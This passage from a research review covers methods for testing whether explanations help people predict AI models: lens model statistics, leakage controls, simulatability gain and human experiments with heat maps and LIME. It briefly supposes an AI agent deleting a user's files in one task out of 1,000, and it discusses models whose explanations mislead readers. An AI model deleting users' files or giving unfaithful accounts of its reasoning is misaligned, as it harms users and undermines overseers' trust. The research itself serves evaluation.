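| Formula fitted to the judge, $G R_e$ | .64 |

The average advantage of the formulas was therefore .09. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated it from the lens model statistics. They did not test the formulas on new cases, though they acknowledge that doing so is the only real test of such a formula. About four-fifths of the tasks were laboratory experiments, many with only two or three cues.

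The formulas' advantage averaged .11 over novices but only .01 over experts, who were the judges in 27 of the tasks. $C$ averaged .17 for experts and .03 for novices, possibly because experts used facts or combinations of facts that the researchers' weighted sums left out. On these figures, replacing a novice with a formula is likely to help, but replacing an expert may gain almost nothing.

The formulas' advantage was also smaller when judges had to find the cues for themselves (.05) than when the experimenter supplied the cue values (.10).

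Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, looked at 31 studies in which judges got no feedback on their accuracy. Formulas fitted to the judges had an average advantage of .07 over them. The advantage was .12 in education but only .01 in medicine, and in business the judges did slightly better than the formulas.

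Kaufmann and colleagues argue that errors in measuring judgments and outcomes hide much of the formulas' advantage over the judges, and they put the true advantage at .23. That figure is hard to accept because it is the difference between a corrected correlation for the formulas (.62) and an uncorrected one for the judges (.39). Using the corrected correlation for the judges (.45) would reduce the advantage to .17.

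### Scoring on averages

The lens model explains how a formula can beat the person it imitates. Recht gives a more general reason to expect formulas to win, based on how researchers score predictions. It applies under the conditions Recht sets for such comparisons: few possible outcomes, machine-readable data and scoring on averages.

Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files, and 70 of them will stay out of trouble if released. A rule has to make the same forecast for all 100, so if it forecasts success, it will be right 70 times. A psychiatrist who knows nothing beyond the files might forecast success for 70 prisoners and failure for 30, choosing between them by feel. The psychiatrist can expect to be right about 58 times, because 70 percent of the success forecasts and 30 percent of the failure forecasts will be correct.

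Recht's proof extends this reasoning to any set of files and any scoring function $S$. Let $n_x$ be the number of people with file $x$, out of $N$ in total, and let $q_x$ be the share of them for whom the outcome occurs. If $p(x)$ is the prediction for everyone with that file, the average score is

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_x \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p(x),1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\Big].$$

Each bracket covers one kind of file, so the best prediction for that file depends only on $q_x$ and the scoring function. If $S$ is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, the best prediction is $q_x$. For the prisoners, the best prediction would be a 70 percent chance of success. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that the choice of score determines which method is best.

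An expert can beat this ideal rule only by using facts missing from the file, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. For clinicians who said that a particular case felt different, Meehl proposed counting how often they were right when they felt that way.

Recht concludes that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition", but the proof applies to a rule that uses the true rates, which nobody knows in advance. With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a million possible files, most of which will have few or no exact precedents. A weighted sum avoids this problem by assuming that each fact contributes separately. That assumption can be wrong, and only data can show whether it reduces accuracy more than an expert's noise does. In medical prognosis, doctors are about as accurate as statistical models. This is consistent with the proof, because real models fall short of the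 ideal rule and doctors may have facts the models lack.

### When the outcome is an AI system's answer

When someone predicts a target model, $Y_e$ is the model's answer and $Y_s$ is the predictor's guess. $R_e$ measures how well a weighted sum of facts in the input predicts the model's answers. It can be high for yes-or-no questions about a table of facts.

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett gave five language models 20 facts about each of 600 loan applicants and asked whether the applicant was a good or bad credit risk. They fitted a weighted sum of the facts to each model's answers and tested it on applicants left out of the fitting. On the measure used for medical prognosis, where .5 is no better than guessing, the sums scored between .91 and .94. The same method scored only .78 when predicting the credit ratings in the historical records. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* notes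 that language models are often more consistent than people when they label data, which may partly explain the gap.

Even a predictable model is hard to predict with the wrong weights. The five models agreed with the historical ratings on only 44 to 54 percent of applicants, and their fitted weights were almost nothing like the lender's. Someone who expected a model to reason as the lender had would have predicted it no better than by tossing a coin. Weighting every fact equally wouldn't necessarily help, because that works only if the predictor knows which way each fact moves the model's judgment.

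A predictor who had seen some of the models' answers could have done very well with almost no knowledge of credit. DeepSeek-v3.2, for example, called only 5.5 percent of the applicants good risks, so predicting "bad" every time would have matched its answer for 94.5 percent of them.

Goldberg proposed bootstrapping for cases where outcomes are unavailable. Anyone who can run the target model can collect its answers and fit a formula directly to them instead of to a human predictor's guesses. Imitating the predictor makes more sense when the model can't be run.

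Recht's conditions are harder to meet when the target model writes open-ended text. Someone first has to sort each response into a few categories, such as complying or refusing, and reduce each input to a list of features. For a second study, Weller and Barkett had a language model convert 1,000 human rights cases into 45 yes-or-no features. They acknowledge that their method misses anything not on the list and any effect that depends on a combination of features. A person reading the full text can notice both. Karelaia and Hogarth's results suggest that formulas have less of an advantage when judges find the cues themselves.

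Fitting a formula to one person's judgments of text may also take more data than researchers usually have. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) applied the lens model to people's evaluations of AI responses. People differed in stable ways, but a short history of one person's choices gave unreliable estimates of that person's weights.

Average scores can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose an AI agent deletes a user's files in one task out of 1,000. A formula that always predicts safe behavior will be right 99.9 percent of the time but will never warn of a deletion. Recht's proof allows a scoring function that penalizes a missed deletion much more heavily than a false alarm, which would change the best rule. But a formula can only learn which tasks are dangerous from past deletions, and there may be very few of them.

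## How to measure whether an explanation helps prediction

To test whether an explanation helps prediction, researchers have to separate the accuracy that comes from reading it from the accuracy that predictors would have reached anyway. For example, someone forecasting DeepSeek-v3.2's opinion of the loan applicants could be right 94.5 percent of the time by always guessing "bad", whatever explanation they read. In 2020, Hase and Bansal ran the first experiment to combine four precautions for separating the two.

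### Four controls

Researchers should explain some inputs and test people on others, because participants can otherwise copy the model's answer from the explanation. LIME's explanations, for example, include the target model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal asked only about inputs they had not explained in both of their tests, but three earlier studies had made the mistake of testing people on explained inputs.

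*Leakage* occurs when an explanation gives away the answer without conveying how the model decides. Explanations in words are especially prone to it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues estimated in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) that about 85 and 97 percent of the explanations in two human-written collections gave away the answer. To correct for this, they classed an explanation as leaking if a predictor could name the output from it without seeing the input. They then measured the improvement in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking items and averaged the two results with equal weight. Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak, and that explanations raise accuracy by 30 points on those items but not at all on the other 10. The ordinary gain would be 27 points and the corrected gain 15.

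A test also needs a baseline, which is the accuracy people reach without explanations. In Hase and Bansal's 2020 study, participants predicted the same items before and after seeing explanations, and Hong and Roth used a similar two-round design in 2026. When both rounds use the same items, an improvement can't come from an easier second set. It could still come from practice, because nobody in the 2020 study repeated the task without explanations. Practice is less of a problem when comparing kinds of explanation, since everyone had the same amount of it.

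The third control is to balance the items by whether the target model was right, so that people can't score well just by answering the questions correctly. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so someone who always predicted the correct answer would score only 50 percent.

Balanced datasets still need a baseline. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave AI predictors a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, but no explanations or examples of the target model's behavior. On several balanced datasets, the predictors still matched the target model more than 70 percent of the time. Only half of the target model's outputs in these datasets were correct, so the predictors must also have matched more than 20 of every 50 errors. The same texts may have misled both the predictors and the target model.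 Poché and colleagues recommend including an even larger share of the target model's errors, because errors reveal more about what is peculiar to that model.

Researchers can also stop predictors from solving the task themselves by replacing answers such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues found that this creates a new kind of leakage. An explanation that only revealed which profession each label stood for scored higher than every real explanation method they tested. They suggest including such an explanation in any test with hidden labels, as a warning of this leakage.

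Instructions to the predictor are a weaker safeguard. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) instructs the predictor to predict the AI's behavior and "not to answer the question yourself". But when Poché and colleagues explicitly told their AI predictors to simulate the target model, their scores generally fell.

Balance matters for changes in the answer too. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and asked predictors what the model would answer without the hint. One group of hints changed the model's answer only 16 percent of the time. A predictor who always expected the same answer would therefore be right 84 percent of the time and never detect a hint's influence. Hase and Potts avoided rewarding this by using the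 geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1-\text{FPR})}.$$

TPR is the share of real changes that the predictor detects, and FPR is the share of unchanged answers that the predictor wrongly expects to change. A predictor who never expects a change has a TPR of zero and therefore a G-mean of zero. Hase and Bansal chose edits so that the output stayed the same half the time, which meant that a predictor who never expected a change would be right only half the time.

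Finally, Hase and Bansal required participants to answer every item. If people can skip items, an explanation that covers only a few easy cases will look very accurate. In one of their examples, Anchor explained a positive rating of a film review with a single condition, the presence of the word "bittersweet". The edited review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied. A participant allowed to skip that item could do so without lowering their measured accuracy, much as Burgess's psychiatrists could make no forecast for some prisoners without lowering theirs.

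### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* lets predictors skip items but adds a second measure to compensate. Suppose a language model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. Readers will expect it to also answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers no, the explanation has misled them. The explanation implies nothing about whether a submarine can fly, so that question would not count.

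Let $C^*$ be the set of changed inputs for which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ the implied answer to a changed input $x'$, and $M(x')$ the model's actual answer. *Precision* is the share of these inputs on which the two agree:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = M(x')].$$

If the bird explanation implies the model will answer yes for penguins, ostriches, hawks and sparrows, but the model answers yes only for hawks and sparrows, the explanation's precision is 50 percent.

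An explanation can achieve high precision by implying very little. "Eagles can fly" would probably never mislead anyone, but it answers few questions about other animals. *Generality* measures how varied the questions in $C^*$ are. It equals 1 minus the average similarity across all pairs of questions. One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of content words two questions share by the total number of distinct content words in the pair. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one of three content words, so their similarity is 1/3. If $C^*$ contained only these two questions, generality would be 2/3.

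The two measures had almost no correlation in the 2023 study, so neither can replace the other. Generality also only partly replaces forced answers, because it shows how varied the remaining questions are but not how many the explanation left open. In a set of general-knowledge questions, annotators found that explanations implied an answer to about 59 percent of the changed questions AI systems had written for the test.

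To test whether precision could distinguish good explanations from bad ones, the researchers made a model defend the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. Precision can therefore detect a gross failure, though not necessarily a subtle one.

Precision is still in use: *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) bases its faithfulness score on it and derives the test inputs from each explanation's claims. This tests an explanation on exactly what it implies, but different explanations are tested on different inputs, so one may score higher because its inputs were easier. Precision also has no baseline, so it counts answers that readers would have guessed correctly without the explanation.

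### Simulatability gain

*Simulatability gain* subtracts the baseline:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the gain is 10 points. The same gain is impossible when predictors are already 95 percent accurate, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the largest improvement available:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

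For the rise from 70 to 80 percent, the normalized gain is 10/30, so the explanation produced a third of the possible improvement. A gain of 1 means predictors became perfect, and a negative gain means the explanations misled them on balance. The measure becomes unstable when baseline accuracy is high. With a baseline of 98 percent, a change of one percentage point in accuracy changes the gain by 0.5.

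The measured benefit of an explanation depends on what predictors see in the baseline. Mayne and colleagues normally show predictors the original question and the target model's answer in both rounds, and add the explanation only in the second. In a separate test, they withheld the question and answer from the first round. Among the Qwen 3 models, the smallest then produced the largest gain, although it did poorly on the normal test. It nearly always chose the same answer within a dataset, so predictors could learn a lot from seeing one of its answers, with or without an explanation.

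How much explanations help also depends on the predictor's ability. With explanations, the accuracy of the weakest of Mayne and colleagues' five predictors rose from 65.0 to 76.9 percent, a normalized gain of about 34 percent. The strongest predictor's accuracy rose from 79.4 to 84.2 percent, a normalized gain of about 23 percent. Without explanations, the weakest predictor wrongly predicted that the target model would change its answer in 38.8 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this error rate to 20.4 percent.

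Any plausible text defending the original answer might have improved predictions to some extent. Mayne and colleagues therefore substituted explanations from other models that had given the same answer, and found that the target model's own explanations helped slightly more. They could not have learned how small this difference was from a baseline with no explanation.

### Choosing the changed inputs

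A counterfactual test can make the same explanation look good or bad, depending on which changes it includes. Mayne and colleagues criticize earlier studies for changing only one thing at a time. Such a test can't show whether an explanation captures how factors combine, for example if a model treats high cholesterol as important only in older patients.

Changing a single feature can also produce a case that makes no sense, because other features would normally change with it. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier automatic method of this kind, it produced an executive with an entry-level salary, and a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. Some of Hase and Bansal's edits were also odd, such as a film review that ended "vibrant with devoid events". They defended these edits because a model responds to any input, and they wanted to assess all its possible behavior.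 That justifies testing how a model handles strange text, but the results are a poor guide to how well explanations work on the inputs people usually give it.

A changed question may also require knowledge that the explanation was never meant to supply. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a model's explanation is that a bee hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram, so they would not balance on a scale. The changed question is whether a pea would balance a dollar bill. The predictor can tell from the explanation that the model compares weights, but also needs to know what weight the model would use for a dollar bill. If that weight is wrong, the model's answer will surprise the predictor even though the explanation was faithful.

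The 2023 researchers knew about this problem. They told annotators to follow the explanation where it was relevant and otherwise use ordinary human knowledge, because finding out what the model believed about every question would take too long. Their precision scores therefore depend on both whether a model follows its explanations and whether it shares people's background knowledge.

Mayne and colleagues tried to avoid all three problems by taking changed inputs from existing datasets. They grouped numbers such as ages into ranges and turned each row of data into a short description. They looked for pairs of rows with a *Hamming distance* of at most two, meaning no more than two features differed. The heart patient in his forties and the otherwise identical patient in his sixties are at a distance of one. If the older man also had high cholesterol, the distance would be two.

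For each row, they built a set of ten similar rows with a mix of correct answers, so that some patients had the disease and others did not. They dropped rows with too few neighbors or too uneven a mix. They then sampled 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets.

Five of the datasets came from real people, but the one about employees was synthetic, and a program generated the moral dilemmas. Mixing the correct answers is different from balancing the target model's right and wrong answers. The difference probably matters less here than on an easier task, because the models were often wrong and predictors could not do well just by solving the problems.

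The limit of two features affects the result. When Mayne and colleagues repeated the test for one model with limits of one, three and five features, normalized gain fell as the distance grew. One would expect this if an explanation mainly describes how a model treats similar cases. Readers therefore can't compare gains from two studies without also comparing the distances used.

Hase and Potts found a much larger difference between kinds of change. They trained models to give explanations that helped a predictor. The predictor's score rose by 35 points when the change removed a hint, but by only 2 points on more varied questions written by a language model. The researchers kept only the varied questions on which the predictor and the target model disagreed about the correct answer, so that the predictor would have to rely on the explanation. The two gains are not quite comparable, because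 the hint tests used the G-mean and the others used accuracy. Even so, a study limited to hints would have made the training look very effective.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took most of their test cases from real conversations with language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers' software renamed the program's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The researchers filtered out edits that changed several things at once or had seemingly arbitrary effects, such as a story's main character becoming Anna instead of Sarah. This filtering makes the questions fairer but also removes some of the erratic behavior that users will encounter.

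### When the model answers inconsistently

A model's inconsistency also limits how much an explanation can help. If a model answers YES to the same question nine times out of ten, the best prediction is YES, which is right 90 percent of the time. If predictors reach 70 percent without explanations, even a perfect explanation can add only 20 of the remaining 30 points, a normalized gain of 67 percent.

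The table compares the measured gain with this ceiling for the two models that Mayne and colleagues ran repeatedly. The ceiling is the normalized gain of an imaginary predictor who always knew the model's most common answer.

| Target model | Measured normalized gain | Estimated upper bound | Measured gain as a share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

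Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved more of what was possible than the other model's, because Qwen3-32B was less consistent and so had a lower ceiling. Without allowing for the ceiling, the two models' explanations look equally useful. For both models, inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

The imaginary predictor knows far more than any reader of an explanation could, so the practical limit may be lower. Karvonen and colleagues say they don't know the ceiling for their test, because some changes may be impossible to predict without running the model. They instead compared each method with a predictor given only the conversation. To reduce the effect of chance, they sampled 30 responses to each prompt. They counted an edit as changing the behavior if the behavior's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency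 moved by 15 points or less.

A faithful explanation of an unstable answer would mention the instability. GPT-5.2 came close when it wrote that it had chosen "arbitrarily" in one moral dilemma where both options led to five deaths. Mayne and colleagues point out that their measure does not account for such explanations. Predictors could use this kind of warning if they gave a probability for each answer instead of having to name a single one.

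### Ratings of explanations

Asking people how good an explanation is is much easier than testing their predictions. Hase and Bansal did both in their counterfactual test. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed "why the system thought what it did", then predicted the system's output on the edited input.

Explanations with higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. For film reviews, a rise in the rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). For data about people's incomes, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3. Explanations that combined several methods were among the highest rated, but they did not clearly improve prediction. Hase and Bansal caution that they did not prove there is no link. Their intervals are consistent with an increase of about 5 percentage points in accuracy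 per rating step, which would be useful if real.

The 2023 study found stronger evidence against relying on ratings. Two models each explained their answers in two ways, giving four explanations for each input. People rated how plausible each explanation was, judging its facts and logic. The average correlation between plausibility and precision was only .012, or .021 when calculated from ranks. Different people's ratings did not agree closely, but they correlated at .388, so disagreement alone can't explain the near-zero correlation with precision.

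One of the study's examples shows how an explanation can be convincing and still mislead. Someone asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. The facts are right and the argument makes sense, but when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 said no. A reader who rated only the first explanation could not have discovered this.

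Researchers who can't test every explanation on people can first test explanations on a program, which is a better shortcut than using ratings. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes how to train a program on the information that participants would see, such as inputs and their explanations, and then test how well it predicts the target model's outputs on new inputs. If the program does much better with one kind of explanation than another, the better kind is worth testing on people. In the tasks they studied, when the program did much better with one kind of explanation, people did too. Chen and colleagues intend the method to help researchers plan experiments with people, not to replace those experiments, because a program may find a pattern in an explanation that no human reader would notice.

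## Experiments with people and feature-based explanations

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers ran several experiments to test whether feature-based explanations help people predict an AI system's behavior. Most showed no clear benefit. The main exceptions were cases where an explanation pointed to something simple that people could recognize in a new input.

### Predicting a vision model's answers and mistakes

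Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, studied a neural network that answers questions about photographs. It picked each answer from a list of 1,000 and had some regular quirks. When asked the color of a small object, for example, it might name the main color of the whole picture.

Each of the 280 online workers saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", paired with 100 images. They practiced on 50 images and took a test on the other 50. Some predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. After each practice prediction, some workers also got feedback on whether the network had been right or what it had answered. The table compares their test accuracy with that of a simple guessing rule.

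| | Whether the network would be right | The network's exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing rule | 58.3% (always "right") | 31.4% (its most common answer to that question) |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Without feedback, people were only slightly better at predicting mistakes than someone who always expected the network to be right. They did worse than the rule at predicting exact answers, because they couldn't know the network's usual answers. After 50 images with feedback, they did almost 20 points better than the rule. They learned, for example, that the network tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and that it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time.

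Some workers also saw an explanation. One kind was a heat map of the image regions and question words the network weighted most. Another was a map from Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal calculations to find the regions that most favored its answer. A third was a bar chart of the network's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. None of these made a detectable difference to either kind of prediction, whether people saw the explanations with feedback, without feedback, or only during practice. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention that when they tried the tasks themselves, they easily saw patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

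Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict the vision model's failures. One that used the model's scores for all 1,000 answers was right 81 percent of the time. It had scores that people never saw and far more training cases, so its accuracy is not clearly another case of mechanical prediction beating human judgment. They warn against using these results to compare the abilities of people and machines. A similar network that used only the top five scores was right 61.4 percent of the time, so the bar charts probably gave people little useful information.

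A program given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the model's failures with 73.1 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for one given the question and the image. The maps therefore contained some information about the failures, but seeing them without feedback did not detectably improve people's predictions.

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, found a likely reason why such maps help people so little. They asked people to predict whether a newer model for the same kind of task would answer correctly. People were right 57.2 percent of the time without a heat map and 56.9 percent of the time with one. They tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the part of the picture relevant to the question, but the model often attended to the right part and still answered incorrectly.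 In one example, someone asks what kind of truck is in the picture. The map highlights the truck, but the model calls the dump truck a pickup.

To check how often this happened, Ray and colleagues compared the maps with records of where people had looked to answer the same questions. The average correlation was .32 when the model was right and .31 when it was wrong. In lens model terms, people were giving weight to a cue that had almost no relation to whether the model was right.

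### Film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students, who made 2,166 predictions of two models' outputs. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing any explanations, the students predicted the film model's outputs with 62.7 percent accuracy and the income model's with 70.7 percent.

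Two of the gains from explanations were statistically significant. LIME's feature weights raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 20.1). Showing students the stored case most similar to an input raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (1.0 to 18.1).

Both results could easily be due to chance. Hase and Bansal reported 20 comparisons, and about one would be significant at the usual 5 percent threshold even if no explanation had any effect. If the comparisons were independent, two or more would be significant about a quarter of the time, but they overlapped because the researchers grouped the same predictions once by dataset and once by type of test. A standard correction for 20 comparisons requires a *p* value below .0025, and the two gains had *p* values of .014 and .032.

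The study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from the other explanations, because most of the confidence intervals extended 8 to 12 points on each side of the estimate. Sixteen of the 20 estimated changes were positive, though practice may account for some of the improvement.

Explanations seemed to work better in the counterfactual test, where accuracy rose with all five kinds, than in the forward test, where it fell slightly with three of them. In the counterfactual test, students could look at the explanation while they made their prediction. In the forward test, they had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples, which some said was hard.

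One item shows how an explanation can help when students can see it. The film model gave a positive rating to "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a smaller negative weight to "sucks". The edited review kept "funny" and "moment" but replaced "sucks" with "bothers". From the weights, a student could work out that the rating would probably stay positive, and it did. Among students who had LIME or the stored case, correct predictions on this item rose from three out of six to five out of six.

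### Formulas that people could calculate

LIME's weights only approximate a neural network, which might be why they help so little. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem by using a pricing formula that they could show in full. The two-feature version was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000.$$

For a two-bathroom, 1,140-square-foot apartment, this gives $1.58 million, which participants saw rounded to $1.6 million. Anyone with a calculator could have predicted every price exactly.

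People who saw this formula made the smallest errors of the four groups, and people who saw the weights of all eight features in the longer formula made the largest. The people who saw all eight weights had everything they needed to calculate the answer, but they did worse than people who had only seen examples of a formula's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US average.

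In the second experiment, people who could see the weights were again worse at correcting the price of the overpriced three-bathroom apartment. This did not happen in the third experiment, where about 1,000 people guessed what each apartment had sold for before they saw the formula. Guessing first may have made them look more closely at the apartment. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual layout. Among those who saw it, the difference between visible and hidden weights largely disappeared. The researchers think the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout.

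People who could not see the weights apparently expected the formula to allow for the apartment's strange layout, so the price they guessed it would give was too low. This made them worse at predicting the formula's output, but it may also have kept their own estimates of the apartment's value closer to a sensible figure.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used two target models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One gives every word a weight and adds up the weights, which is simple in form but much longer than a formula with two features. The other is BERT, a neural network that processes text. Both models were right almost 90 percent of the time, while people can tell genuine reviews from fake ones only about 60 percent of the time. Participants therefore couldn't predict the models well just by judging the reviews themselves.

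The 173 participants guessed a model's verdict on each review, then edited the review to make the model less confident in that verdict. They could see the effect of each edit immediately. They tried an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each person saw the model's response to about 225 texts. Some groups also saw highlighted words during practice, but not during the test. The table gives the share of verdicts people guessed correctly and the average drop in the model's confidence, in percentage points, after their edits in the test.

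| Target model | Explanation during practice | Verdicts guessed correctly | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-weight model | None | 53.1% | 5.9 |
| Word-weight model | Its own weights | 54.5% | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT | Weights from a simpler imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 |
| BERT | The same weights and a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 23.6 |

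Integrated gradients finds each word's weight by tracking how the output changes as the input moves from a neutral starting point to the actual text. None of the explanations significantly changed how well people guessed the verdicts. Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones, because people could test the models freely and one of the models was only a weighted sum.

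The edits show that people learned something about how to change BERT's verdicts from a list of words. The researchers fitted a word-weight model to imitate BERT's verdicts on about 13,700 other reviews, then showed some participants the 20 words that counted most toward each verdict. Those participants got BERT to change its verdict on 31.6 percent of the test reviews, compared with 12.4 percent for people who had seen no explanation.

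Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few links between words and verdicts without grasping how all the words combine. Dawes thought much the same of experts. A person may need to know only a few influential words to change a verdict, but has to weigh every word in the review to predict one. A formula can do this easily. The imitation agreed with BERT on 88.2 percent of the extra reviews, although some of that agreement may be chance fit if the figure includes reviews used to build it. People who had seen the imitation's weights predicted at most about 60 percent of BERT's verdicts correctly.

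### Pictures that showed people what to look for

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest positive results. In it, 1,150 participants predicted how a neural network would classify pictures. Each person saw five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures, and repeated this twice. Some people saw heat maps with the practice pictures, but nobody saw them in the tests. Participants could look back at the practice pictures, so they didn't have to rely on memory as Hase and Bansal's students did.

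The researchers compared six ways of making heat maps on three tasks. In one task, the network told huskies from wolves using the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. In another, it sorted leaves into two plant families that people couldn't easily tell apart by shape. In the last, it often confused two kinds of fox. The husky and fox tests used equal numbers of the network's right and wrong answers.

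The table gives average accuracy over the three tests for three of the methods. The "irrelevant map" highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture and did not depend on the network.

| What people saw in practice | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Irrelevant map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
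| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

Grad-CAM improved predictions by about 21 points on the husky task, much more than in the other studies. The comparison with the irrelevant map shows that this gain did not come merely from highlighting making people pay attention. The best methods added about 10 points on the leaves task, and no method helped significantly on the foxes task.

The ranking of the methods also changed between tasks. Saliency had no significant effect on the husky task but was among the best for leaves, while Grad-CAM's gain on leaves was not significant. Someone choosing a method for a new system therefore could not safely rely on its success with a different system.

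Colin and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a heat map shows which part of a picture affects a network's answer, but not which features of that part matter. On the husky task, knowing the location was nearly enough. Once people saw that the highlights fell on the background, they could compare the backgrounds with the network's answers and apply the rule they found to new pictures. But if a map highlights a fox's ear, people still don't know whether the network is responding to the ear's length, color or shape.

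To test this idea, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Maps helped less when the regions were more alike, and the foxes' highlighted regions were very similar. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways.

A standard automatic test of a map's faithfulness removes the pixels that the map marks as most important and measures how much the network's output changes. Maps that did well on this test were no better at helping people predict the network, and may have been slightly worse.

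The distinction between "where" and "what" also fits the results for questions about photographs. A map that highlights a truck shows people that the model has found the truck, but they need to know whether the model can distinguish a dump truck from a pickup.

### Information about what a model gets wrong

Some other positive results come from giving people evidence about a model's performance. Ray and colleagues trained a second program to predict when their photograph model would fail, and highlighted the parts of each picture that led this program to predict a failure. When people saw these "error maps" along with heat maps of the model's attention, they correctly predicted about 60 percent of the time whether the model would be right, compared with 57.2 percent without any maps.

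With one version of the error maps, people correctly predicted 60.4 percent of the model's failures, compared with 49.3 percent without maps. But their accuracy on its correct answers fell from 64.0 to 59.5 percent, so part of the improvement came from expecting failure more often. Overall accuracy rose by only about 3 percentage points, though Ray and colleagues describe the improvement as about 30 percent. The program that produced the maps was right about 70 percent of the time, so people would probably have done better by just following its predictions.

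Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, got a somewhat larger gain without using feature weights. Their target model answered questions that take two steps, such as naming the mother of a company's co-founder. The researchers also had the model answer each step as a separate question, in this case who co-founded the company and who that man's mother was. The model got 85.1 percent of these simpler questions right when it answered the two-step question correctly, and 64.4 percent when it didn't.

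Fifty people judged whether each of the model's main answers was correct, and half of the answers were. People who saw only the question and the main answer were right 58.2 percent of the time. When they also saw the simpler questions with the model's answers, they were right 63.5 percent of the time. Seeing the simpler questions without the answers didn't help, so the benefit came from the answers. Showing people these answers is closer to checking a model with a few test questions than to explaining how it works. The experiment also tests whether people can judge an answer rather than predict it.

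*The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) reports a stronger result for one of the two models it tested. Participants watched one model answer 100 questions about photographs and repeatedly ranked four types of question by how well the model handled them. Both models were best at questions about actions and worst at counting. For one model, the final rankings of people who saw heat maps correlated .92 with the true order, compared with .61 for people who did not see them. For the other model, the correlations were .81 and .76, a difference that was not statistically significant.

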